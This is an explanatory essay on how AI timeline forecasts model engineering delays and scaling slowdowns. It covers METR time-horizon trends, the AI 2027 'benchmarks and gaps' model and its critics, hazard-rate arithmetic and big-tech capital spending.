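# Modelling engineering delays and scaling slowdowns in AI timeline forecasts

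## What is being forecast and the two ways it can come late

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability. Forecasters usually give a probability distribution over dates and quote the median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. AI systems have improved at a fairly steady rate for some years, so most forecasters start by extending that trend to find the year it reaches the chosen level. AI can still reach that level later than forecast, for two different reasons.

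Suppose a laboratory wants an AI that can do the work of its own software engineers. It has the chips and a training method that works in small trials, but it needs two more years to collect the right data, build practice environments, connect the system to real tools and find its failures. Forecasters often call this work "schlep" (from the Yiddish for hauling), and the time it takes is an *engineering delay*. Suppose instead that the laboratory has a working system that improves with each larger version. Progress will still slow if the laboratory lacks the money, chips or electricity to keep enlarging its training runs at the old pace, or if each enlargement brings a smaller improvement than the last. This fall in the rate of progress is a *scaling slowdown*.

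An engineering delay adds time to a forecast, while a scaling slowdown stretches the time remaining. The two can interact, depending on how the forecaster measures the engineering work. A *calendar delay* of twelve months always lasts twelve months. A *progress gap* of twelve months is work that would take twelve months at some reference pace of AI progress, so it takes twenty-four if the pace halves. A modeller can give each slowdown its own component, with its own evidence, or combine both into a single yearly probability of arrival. The single probability is easier to state, but readers can't tell from it which slowdown is making the forecast later.

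### Milestones

The *milestone* is the level of AI ability whose arrival date is being forecast, and the choice of milestone can matter more than anything else in the forecast. In a 2023 dialogue on timelines, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil used a broad milestone, the point at which AI could automate 99% of remote jobs. Those jobs include accounting, law and design as well as programming.

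*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts a much narrower milestone, the *superhuman coder*, for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. A superhuman coder is an AI system that a company could run, on 5% of its computing budget, as thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition leaves out deciding which experiments are worth running. Because it includes speed and cost, a system with all the skill of a superhuman coder would not count if it were too expensive to run at that scale.

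The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later adopted a somewhat weaker milestone, the *automated coder*. An AI meets this milestone if the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition drops the factors of thirty but relies on a choice that no company is likely to face in exactly that form.

These milestones leave different amounts of room for engineering delay. A coding system has to fit into a handful of AI companies that know exactly what they want from it. Automating 99% of remote jobs means fitting systems into hundreds of occupations, many with their own software and unwritten rules. Expert surveys indicate the size of the effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers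 whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work, the median was 2116.

### Compute, algorithms and the time horizon

Two inputs drive most of the trends that forecasters extend. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model; it grows when a developer uses more chips or better ones, or runs them for longer. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in method, and the usual measure of it is how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. Multiplying the two gives *effective compute*. A laboratory that trains with ten times the compute, using methods three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute thirtyfold. (The measure has a soft spot. "Three times as efficient" means little until someone names the test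 on which the two methods match, so effective compute always leans on some measure of ability.)

The measure of ability that forecasters lean on most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced it, ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled human. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve:

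$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works unaided. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current figures. A two-hour horizon also does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human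 times come from people new to the project, who are more like a freelancer in the first week than an engineer who knows the code.

### How fast the horizon grows

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the doubling time. The result depends heavily on the fit's start date. The last column converts the newer doubling times into growth per year.

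| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

A five-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 18 hours at the rate in the top row and about 87 hours at the rate in the bottom row. Some of the recent acceleration comes from the change of tasks. The new task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper.

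Choosing which row to extend is partly a judgement about scaling. The long fit uses the most data, while the short one reflects the methods that laboratories use now. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, put current growth at about tenfold a year. It expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not continue at the same rate once it took up a sizeable part of their compute. Evidence from later in the year points against a slowdown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR study, published on 5 November, which concluded that progress at the AI company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important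 data, so outsiders can do little to check the figure.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly a choice of row can go wrong. In mid-January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for a faster trend and set her median at 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, with a lower end close to the estimate for Opus 4.5.

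The interval is so wide because few of the tasks are still hard for strong models. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take humans eight hours or more, METR had human timings for five and estimates for the rest. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the curve-fitting, which had included a penalty on steep curves. This made the curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizon of strong models. The correction cut recent models' figures by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the January doubling times in the table are probably a little too short.

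Later in March, a METR (2026) review of the remaining uncertainties found that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the data are edited so that Opus 4.6 passes every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did, its estimated horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer has to bend to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. Estimates of horizons this long therefore depend in good part on the shape of the curve. In May METR added a notice to its figures that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Earlier in the year, one of the original paper's main authors had already complained in a METR (2026) note that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

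On 20 November METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 16-hour notice applies to the older tasks, and the update adds much longer ones, along with more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the exponential trend continues where a computer can check success, but that the models do worse where the work takes judgement. When the models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays from The Information a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of roughly a human work week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.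 These figures are third-hand and deserve some caution. If they are right, the horizon is still growing about tenfold a year and has not slowed as some expected for 2026.

Ramez Naam thinks forecasters should stop extrapolating this curve. He argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and OpenAI's internal data supports him. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October. This suggests the agents succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, which is far shorter than a work week.

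The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. Going from three hours to forty takes a little under four doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would stay about 13 months behind the benchmark, which would be a tolerable correction. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would be a bigger problem for the forecast. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's curve predict. But four months is a short record, and OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, from 23%.

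### From a trend to a date

A forecaster needs a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time to turn the trend into a date for a milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic started in March 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and used a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about a month and a half of working time. Reaching that horizon takes ten doublings, which at 4.5 months each end in December 2028.

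The forecast depends as much on how the doubling time changes as on its current length. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because an AI that can do one-month tasks may need little further improvement to do two-month tasks. The same ten doublings then take about 29 months and end in August 2027. They also gave a 10% chance to each doubling taking 10% longer, which pushes the date to early 2031. In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to no more than 45 months however many doublings are needed, so even an infinite time horizon would arrive by December 2028. Lifland's central target was ten years of work, far beyond Jurkovic's, but with acceleration it takes only about eight months longer to reach.

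None of these inputs is known precisely, so forecasters use *Monte Carlo simulation*. They give each input a range of values and their probabilities. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. The collected dates form the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic's doubling time, for example, had an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. Their simulations also allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. Both had a median of 2027, with 80% ranges of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic. A month later, after criticism, Lifland's revised version of the model gave a median of 2029.

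A distribution of this kind can serve as the *baseline forecast*, to which a modeller then adds extra engineering delay or a scaling slowdown. The baseline usually includes some of both already. Lifland and Jurkovic's model allows about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and its 10% chance that doublings lengthen is a form of scaling slowdown. The historical trend also reflects years of routine engineering work. A modeller who adds a delay therefore has to ask how much of it the baseline already includes.

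### The hazard rate

Some forecasts skip the trend and state a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the milestone arrives now, given that it has not arrived yet. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, the probability of still waiting after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the median is the time at which this reaches one half, $\ln 2 / \lambda$. A constant 15% a year, taken continuously, gives 0.693 / 0.15, or 4.6 years. (If 15% is instead the chance over each whole year, the median is 4.3 years.)

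A constant hazard has no memory, so after three years of waiting the median arrival is still 4.6 years away, as though nobody had made any progress in the meantime. Extending a trend instead gives a hazard that is near zero while the horizon is far from its target and rises steeply as it gets close. Any distribution of arrival dates that a simulation produces can be rewritten as a time-varying hazard $h(t)$, with $e^{-\int_0^t h(u)\,du}$ as the probability of still waiting at time $t$. Both slowdowns can therefore always be combined into one rate, but it is hard to choose the right rate without first working out what each slowdown does.

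### What the dates leave out

Most of these dates are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumes no large catastrophe such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption to supply chains. The AI Futures Project's later forecasts similarly assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts therefore leave out war, regulation and deliberate pauses, although laboratories did pause some of their training in 2026. They do cover engineering delays, as well as scaling slowdowns caused by cost or technology rather than by a decision to stop.

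The excluded factors can shift a forecast by years. In April 2025, Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028. His overall forecast was 2030, after he adjusted for factors outside the models such as geopolitics and the wider economy.

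## Estimating the time lost to engineering work

In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, three forecasters estimated how long it would take until AI could automate 99% of remote jobs. Habryka gives their medians as 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. All three expected practical difficulties to delay AI, and they discussed how to quantify the delay. They made one overall correction to the baseline, but a forecaster can instead list the remaining work and add up how long each piece will take.

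### Adding years or multiplying them

Companies turned language models into products more slowly than Cotra had expected. The products did not reach the level she had pictured in 2021 until 2023. She attributed this to the amount of detail in the real world and how painful it is to make anything work there. Kokotajlo agreed that he had underrated such delays. He had assumed that at least one laboratory would eagerly take the fastest route to powerful AI, but none had. He now thought that schlep and the laboratories' lack of conviction might hold AI back more than a shortage of compute over the next five years.

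He did not think correcting the mistake would add many years, though. Engineering work delays the AI but does not raise the amount of compute it needs. He would therefore add about three years to any forecast, whatever its length. Erdil would instead multiply the forecast by some factor, in AI as in any other field, unless he had a strong reason specific to the field for adding years.

Adding three years and doubling the forecast barely differ on short forecasts, since doubling a three-year forecast also adds three years. On a 13-year forecast, adding three years gives 16 years and doubling gives 26. The two rules also affect the hazard differently over time. The constant hazard of 15% a year gives a median wait of 4.6 years. Adding three years sets the hazard to zero for three years and then restores it, which raises the median to 7.6 years. Doubling the forecast halves the hazard from the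 start, which raises the median to 9.2 years. If the milestone has still not arrived after three years, the median remaining wait is 4.6 years under the added delay and 9.2 years under the doubled forecast.

Kokotajlo defended adding by citing the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take because they picture each step going well. He argued that it distorts forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, but not forecasts that extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, in case things go wrong. He applied the same distinction to his own forecast. He could easily picture the milestone arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027. His longer scenarios looked to him more like extrapolated trends, and he found it very implausible that he should add, say, fifteen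 years to his median.

The slope of a measured trend reflects how long things really took, including the time lost to problems that nobody foresaw. METR's time horizons are an example, since Cotra's forecast for 2026 underestimated the pace of progress.

But a forecaster who extrapolates a trend, such as growth in computing power, also has to decide what level is enough. The trend doesn't supply that number, so the forecaster usually has to guess it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AI comparable to the human brain by about 2010. Cotra thought he looked very good in hindsight because he had based his forecast on computing power. Erdil replied that if such AI arrived in 2037, the wait would have been 49 years instead of 22, more than twice as long. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in 1999 Moravec moved his date to 2040, while in about 2000 Ray Kurzweil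 and Shane Legg each settled on the late 2020s. These few forecasts are too little evidence for a multiplier of two, but they show that a forecast based on a trend can still be much too early.

Erdil's 40 years reflects doubts about scaling as well as about engineering. In the dialogue that Habryka moderated, he said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he trusted the compute-based models that she and Kokotajlo used. He gave those models a 50% chance of having captured most of what matters. If they had not, he saw no other clear path to the milestone and defaulted to much longer timescales, so he gave a one-in-three chance of waiting more than 75 years. A modeller who used his figure as the engineering component and then added a separate scaling slowdown would count the doubts about scaling twice.

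Cotra argued that when a forecast is as short as four years, uncertainty about any input pushes the date later, because the date has little room to move earlier. Erdil wondered why the same wouldn't hold for twenty years. Cotra didn't think that view was insane, but said there were many more examples of big, difficult changes to society over twenty years than over four. If she is right, short forecasts need a larger correction relative to their length, which favours adding a delay to the forecast over multiplying its length by a fixed factor.

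### What the trend already contains

Whichever rule a forecaster prefers, the correction should cover only work that the baseline leaves out. Cotra suspected that every half-step between GPT versions had required hard work on many different problems. Developers had to find ways to handle long inputs with less computation, split training across many chips without leaving them idle, and refine the finished model until people could use it. A trend through those models already includes the time this work took.

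Suppose the milestone is $N$ doublings of the time horizon away, and that each past doubling included $e$ months of engineering work. Extending the trend then allows for $Ne$ months of engineering. If future doublings need $e'$ months each, the extra delay is only

$$N(e' - e).$$

If engineering work rises from 2 to 2.5 months per doubling, the extra delay over ten doublings is five months. A modeller who added the full 25 months would count 20 of them twice.

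Kokotajlo's three-year allowance for engineering made sense because he and Cotra worked from forecasting models that estimate how much compute the milestone needs and when developers will have it. Those models include little of the time between having enough compute and having a working system. METR's time horizons come from testing finished AI models on tasks, after their developers have done the engineering. Adding the same three years to a time-horizon forecast would count much of that work twice.

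The time-horizon trend even includes some work that isn't needed to reach the superhuman coder milestone. METR's data are for public models, but a company reaches the milestone once it has the system internally. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore subtract a release lag, with a median of 1.2 months and an 80% range of one week to six months.

The time-horizon trend doesn't account for differences between the test tasks and real engineering work. In a follow-up to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the automated tests in the SWE-bench benchmark. Some of the rejected changes broke coding conventions or unrelated code, and others did not actually fix the bug. A time horizon based on automated tests doesn't include the time needed to correct these problems.

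One way to allow for the difference is to require a longer time horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about six months on real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, partly because they leave out difficulties of real work and partly because METR's human timings do not come from the best experts. Going from six months to ten years of working time takes a little over four doublings, or about 19 months at his starting rate of 4.5 months per doubling. The adjustment is simple, but it combines several problems into one number. Lifland put more weight on a second model that lists them separately.

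### Listing the remaining work

The second model in the AI 2027 forecast, "benchmarks and gaps", takes as its baseline the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, such as making code run faster or fine-tuning a small language model. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They counted the benchmark as mastered at an average score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could reach with eight hours per task. They expected agents at that level to still need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks.

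In the model, seven gaps then separate such an agent from a superhuman coder. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates of the gaps' sizes. The figures below are medians, in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Well-specified projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
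| Engineering complexity | Large changes to more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Thirty agents per human engineer, each thirty times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
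| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Each gap ends at a milestone that includes everything in the rows above it. A laboratory will work on several of these problems at once, so each gap is meant to cover only the time still needed after the previous milestone. The model can therefore add the gaps together, but a forecaster has to guess how much of each problem will already be solved when that milestone is reached.

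FutureSearch's total is by far the longest, even though its figure for the time horizon is the smallest. Without the time horizon row, the sums are 24.5 months for Lifland, 16.6 for Jurkovic and 61.9 for FutureSearch. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for mastering RE-Bench, so their disagreement about the gaps probably explains most of the difference between their results. Lifland's median from this model was December 2028 and FutureSearch's was January 2032.

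### How the forecasters sized the gaps

The estimate for the time-horizon gap is based on the most data. Lifland expected an agent that masters RE-Bench to have an 80% horizon of a little under three hours, and the next milestone to require about 90 hours, which is five doublings. At his median estimate of three months per doubling, this would take 15 months. His simulation, which also accounts for uncertainty and for changes in the doubling time, gives 18 months.

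Lifland noticed that longer tasks in METR's set also involve more code, roughly in proportion. The engineering complexity milestone requires working with files that contain 25 times as much code in total as the previous milestone, but not changing many more lines. He guessed that this was equivalent to making the whole task four times as big, or two doublings, which would take six months at three months each. He then halved the estimate to three months because nothing else about the tasks would be getting harder. The three-month doubling time doesn't fit well with the rest of the model, because it is the same as his median at the start of the time-horizon gap, five doublings earlier. In the simulations where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen below two months by this point.

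Schwarz, who worked on FutureSearch's forecast, explains its larger figures in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. He thinks 20,000-line code changes differ in kind from smaller ones, so a trend from smaller changes is weak evidence about them. Developers might need to train models on artificial examples of good 20,000-line changes, and FutureSearch allowed considerable time for getting such data to work.

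The largest disagreement is over feedback loops. RE-Bench gives an agent a scoring function that it can consult whenever it likes, and agents lean on this heavily. They called it 25 to 37 times an hour, against 3.4 times for human experts. An agent can also make many attempts and keep the one with the best score. Lifland estimated the gap in three steps:

1. Taking away the many attempts costs 1 to 18 months of progress.
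2. Real work gives much less feedback even than that, so he multiplied by between 2 and 10.
3. The earlier milestones will already have solved 50% to 90% of the problem, so he kept between 10% and 50% of the result.

He asked a language model to combine these ranges and used its answer, roughly 0.8 to 45 months, because it looked about right to him.

Jurkovic checked his guess against METR's results on "messier" tasks, which have less clear feedback. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks in early 2025 matched what AI had achieved on tidy ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was seven months. These lags were measured, but there are only two of them, and the success rate on the longer tasks was only about 10%. Jurkovic chose a median of three months, partly because he thought training on easy-to-check tasks might carry over well to others.

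Schwarz thinks both are too optimistic. If a task takes a person six months, people may need about six months to produce a training example or check an answer. He doubts anyone could develop an AI for such tasks in much less time.

The cost-and-speed gap depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. Making a system thirty times cheaper takes about 18 months if prices fall tenfold a year, ten months if they fall fiftyfold, and six if they fall a thousandfold. The research group Epoch AI found a median fall of fiftyfold a year on several benchmarks, and Lifland saw signs of a thousandfold annual fall on RE-Bench. FutureSearch expected the decline to slow to about tenfold a year. Lifland later found a mistake in his reasoning about how speed and cost combine. Correcting it would have raised his estimate from 6.9 months to about nine using the RE-Bench data, or 22 using Epoch's.

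The figures for parallel projects and specialisation are small because these gaps overlap with the earlier ones and because fine-tuning a model for a company's own code is usually quick. The last row allows for surprises. Schwarz thinks the most likely one is communication between agents, which have to agree on an approach, divide up the work and combine the results.

### Why the total exceeds the sum of the medians

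For every gap except the time horizon, the forecasters gave an 80% range and the model fitted a *lognormal* distribution to it, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The quantity can't fall below zero but has a long tail of high values. The median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the range. Lifland's range for engineering complexity was 0.5 to 18 months, so the median is three months. The mean is about eight months, because in a few simulated futures the gap takes years to close.

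Adding the medians of skewed quantities doesn't generally give the median of their total. Suppose two tasks each take 1, 3 or 9 months with equal probability, independently of each other. Each has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18, so the median total is 10 months. With more tasks, it becomes more likely that at least one runs very late and delays the whole project.

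The effect disappears if the tasks always run late together. Both then take 1, 3 or 9 months, so the totals are 2, 6 or 18 months and the median is 6 again. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the gaps to be related, since if one ability is hard for AI to acquire, the others probably are too. Their simulation therefore draws the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7, between independence and perfect correlation. The medians of Lifland's last six gaps sum to 24.5 months, but with this correlation the median of the total is roughly 30 months. The 80% range for the total runs from about half a year to more than a decade.

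So the sums in the table understate the forecasters' median totals. A higher correlation lowers the median total and makes extreme totals more likely, because a quick gap less often makes up for a slow one.

### Missing abilities and practical work

Lifland's three months for the "engineering complexity" gap are the extra time until an AI can handle a very large codebase. Despite its name, the gap does not measure work by human engineers. It describes an ability that the AI lacks, and a laboratory could close it by training a better model, without any schlep.

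The rows for time horizon, feedback loops and parallel projects also cover abilities the AI still lacks. Specialisation and cost are closer to ordinary engineering delay, because by that stage the AI can do this kind of work but the company still has to adapt it to its own projects and make it cheap and fast enough to run at scale. By this classification, practical work accounts for 8.6 of Lifland's 42.5 months, 6.4 of Jurkovic's 32.6 and 15.9 of FutureSearch's 74.6, or about a fifth of each total. A modeller who entered the whole list as engineering delay would overstate that delay about fivefold, before deciding how to treat the "other" row.

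It is not always clear whether a delay comes from engineering work or from a need for more scale. Schwarz expects the feedback gap to be long because training data for it are slow to make, but making training data is itself engineering work, or schlep. Kokotajlo and Cotra ran into the same difficulty in the Habryka dialogue. Cotra took the late arrival of useful products as a sign that a system able to speed up AI research needed much more scale. Kokotajlo thought existing systems were capable of more and that people had not yet solved the practical problems of using them. A late product can be evidence for either view, but the forecasts differ because only on Cotra's view would slower scaling lengthen the wait.

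### Calendar delay or progress gap

The AI 2027 model measures every gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, so a gap takes longer to cross when progress slows. The model then assumes that AI speeds up the work and that compute grows more slowly from 2029. FutureSearch's feedback gap is 18.3 months. If progress ran at half the 2024 pace, that gap would take 36.6 months to cross, about a year and a half longer than a fixed calendar delay of 18.3 months.

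The AI Futures Project describes two older models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, that use a different unit, effective compute, to measure the distance from automating 20% of research tasks to automating all of them. That distance also takes longer to cover when compute grows more slowly.

A modeller can choose the unit by asking whether better chips and algorithms would shorten the work. They would shorten the cost-and-speed gap, so it should be a progress gap. They would barely shorten a six-month wait to see whether a six-month project succeeded, or a fixed period of testing before release, so these are calendar delays. Some entries need splitting. The feedback gap, for example, includes both an ability that AI will acquire as models improve and the time people need to check long pieces of work. Kokotajlo's three years are expressed as a calendar delay, but he also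 expected AI to automate much of the schlep by the time it could do a remote engineer's job. If so, the three years should shrink as AI improves.

### Objections to the list

A critic in *Comments on “AI 2027”* argues that this way of forecasting has a poor record. People are bad at guessing which abilities a job needs, so they find new gaps as soon as AI has crossed the old ones. The critic also sees no particular reason to accept these seven gaps, which don't include the one the critic hears about most often, the ability to come up with new ideas.

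Lifland replied that a superhuman coder has little need of that ability, which AI already has to some extent. This is a fair answer for the narrow milestone, whose definition leaves out deciding which experiments to run, but it would not apply to a forecast of fully automated research. On the record of past lists, he granted that people had once thought chess required general intelligence, and that forecasters should learn from such mistakes. But he thought it had usually been clearer that mastering earlier benchmarks would leave AI nowhere near a superhuman coder. The model accounts for new gaps in its "other" row, for which the forecasters' median estimates range from three months to almost fifteen.

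The critic also argues that a date of 2027 is too precise. Estimates that multiply and add rough guesses are normally accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, which could put the answer anywhere between two months and two decades. The estimate of the feedback gap in particular looked far too small to the critic, because companies train their models to do well on benchmarks and because some skills depend too much on context for any benchmark to capture.

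Lifland accepted that he had made quick guesses and that the forecast should have a long tail. His 90th percentile for the superhuman coder was already later than 2050. He doubted that better guesses about feedback would change the median much, but FutureSearch's results suggest otherwise. Its estimate for the feedback gap is 12 months longer than his, which is more than a third of the 32-month difference between their totals.

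The AI Futures Project defended its modelling more generally in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, arguing that the alternative to a model is intuition alone, which is worse than intuition with a model. Correcting the faults found by titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, and by another reader, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the simpler time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. This 27-month shift is slightly more than the sum of his medians for the last six gaps, so mistakes in the structure and the code can matter as much as the sizes of the gaps.

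The objections are stronger against the totals than against the list itself. A list lets critics say which row they think is wrong and by how much, as Schwarz did, which they couldn't do with a single overall correction of three years. But the total is still a guess because each row is a guess, so the modeller also needs some outside evidence of how late such work tends to run.

### Delays in comparable technologies

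Self-driving cars are the usual comparison. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra said that computer vision had seemed good enough for driving five to ten years earlier, except in rare or adversarial situations, but self-driving cars were only starting to become viable in 2023. Developers had needed larger vision models and a lot of tinkering with the cars. This suggests a delay of five to ten years, but part of it was due to the limits of the vision models, and it is hard to say how much was due to practical work.

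A superhuman coder may be easier to develop than a self-driving car, because a single driving error can kill someone, while a coder can often fix a program that fails a test. Kokotajlo similarly argued that AI agents need not avoid every mistake as long as they notice enough of them and recover. Automating 99% of remote jobs looks more like self-driving, because many of those jobs have rare but very important cases and no automatic test to catch mistakes in them.

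The AI industry's own delays have been shorter. Lifland and Jurkovic report a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its main training run, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one month. These figures cover only the final work on a system that already performed well. At the other extreme, Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of productive people would take a few years, and perhaps a decade, to transform the economy. That time is spent on adoption, so it should not count towards a milestone defined only by what AI can do.

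The choice of comparison can therefore change the estimate from months to a decade. Selection also biases the estimate. People cite self-driving cars in these arguments because the cars were famously late, and an estimate based on famous delays will be too long. A fair sample would also include forecasts that turned out too cautious, such as Cotra's for time horizons in 2026.

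## Deciding when and how sharply scaling slows

To add a scaling slowdown to a forecast, a modeller has to choose when it starts and how deep it goes. Both depend on what is slowing. Roughly,

$$\text{pace of progress} = \text{gain from each tenfold increase in compute} \times \text{tenfold increases per year}.$$

A laboratory whose compute grows fourfold a year gets a tenfold increase every 20 months. If growth drops to twofold a year, the next tenfold increase takes 40 months and the pace of improvement halves. The pace also halves if compute keeps growing fourfold a year but each tenfold increase brings half as much improvement as before. Forecasters can date a slowdown in compute growth fairly well from company accounts and building sites. Shrinking gains are harder to date, because companies keep most of the relevant measurements secret.

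### How long the money lasts

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training runs could keep growing at their usual rate until 2030, with power and chip supply as the tightest limits. The study assessed what was physically possible and left open whether companies would pay for it, but so far they have. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for the whole year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October.

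In the same quarter, the four companies' cash capital spending rose 108% on the year, while their cash from operations rose only 10%, according to a broker's note in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). Only Microsoft generated enough cash from operations to cover its capital spending. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and fall about $163 billion short, as LaC News24 reports in *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). They can borrow for a while, but their borrowing can't double every year.

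*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates how much compute growth slows once spending stops rising. The largest training systems cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026, rising about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has passed some important thresholds by then. Raw compute had been growing 3.55-fold a year. With flat spending, it would grow only through better chips, at about 1.4-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take almost seven years instead of under two. One commenter expected chip production to keep rising and estimated later growth at 1.56-fold a year, in which case a tenfold increase would still take about five years.

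Plans for 2027 already imply a mild slowdown. The market researcher TrendForce puts the capital spending of nine large cloud companies at $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and at over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, the companies' compute purchases grow about 2.9-fold in 2026 and 2.2-fold in 2027. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, that growth is about a quarter slower in 2027. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, as 聯合新聞網 reports in *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

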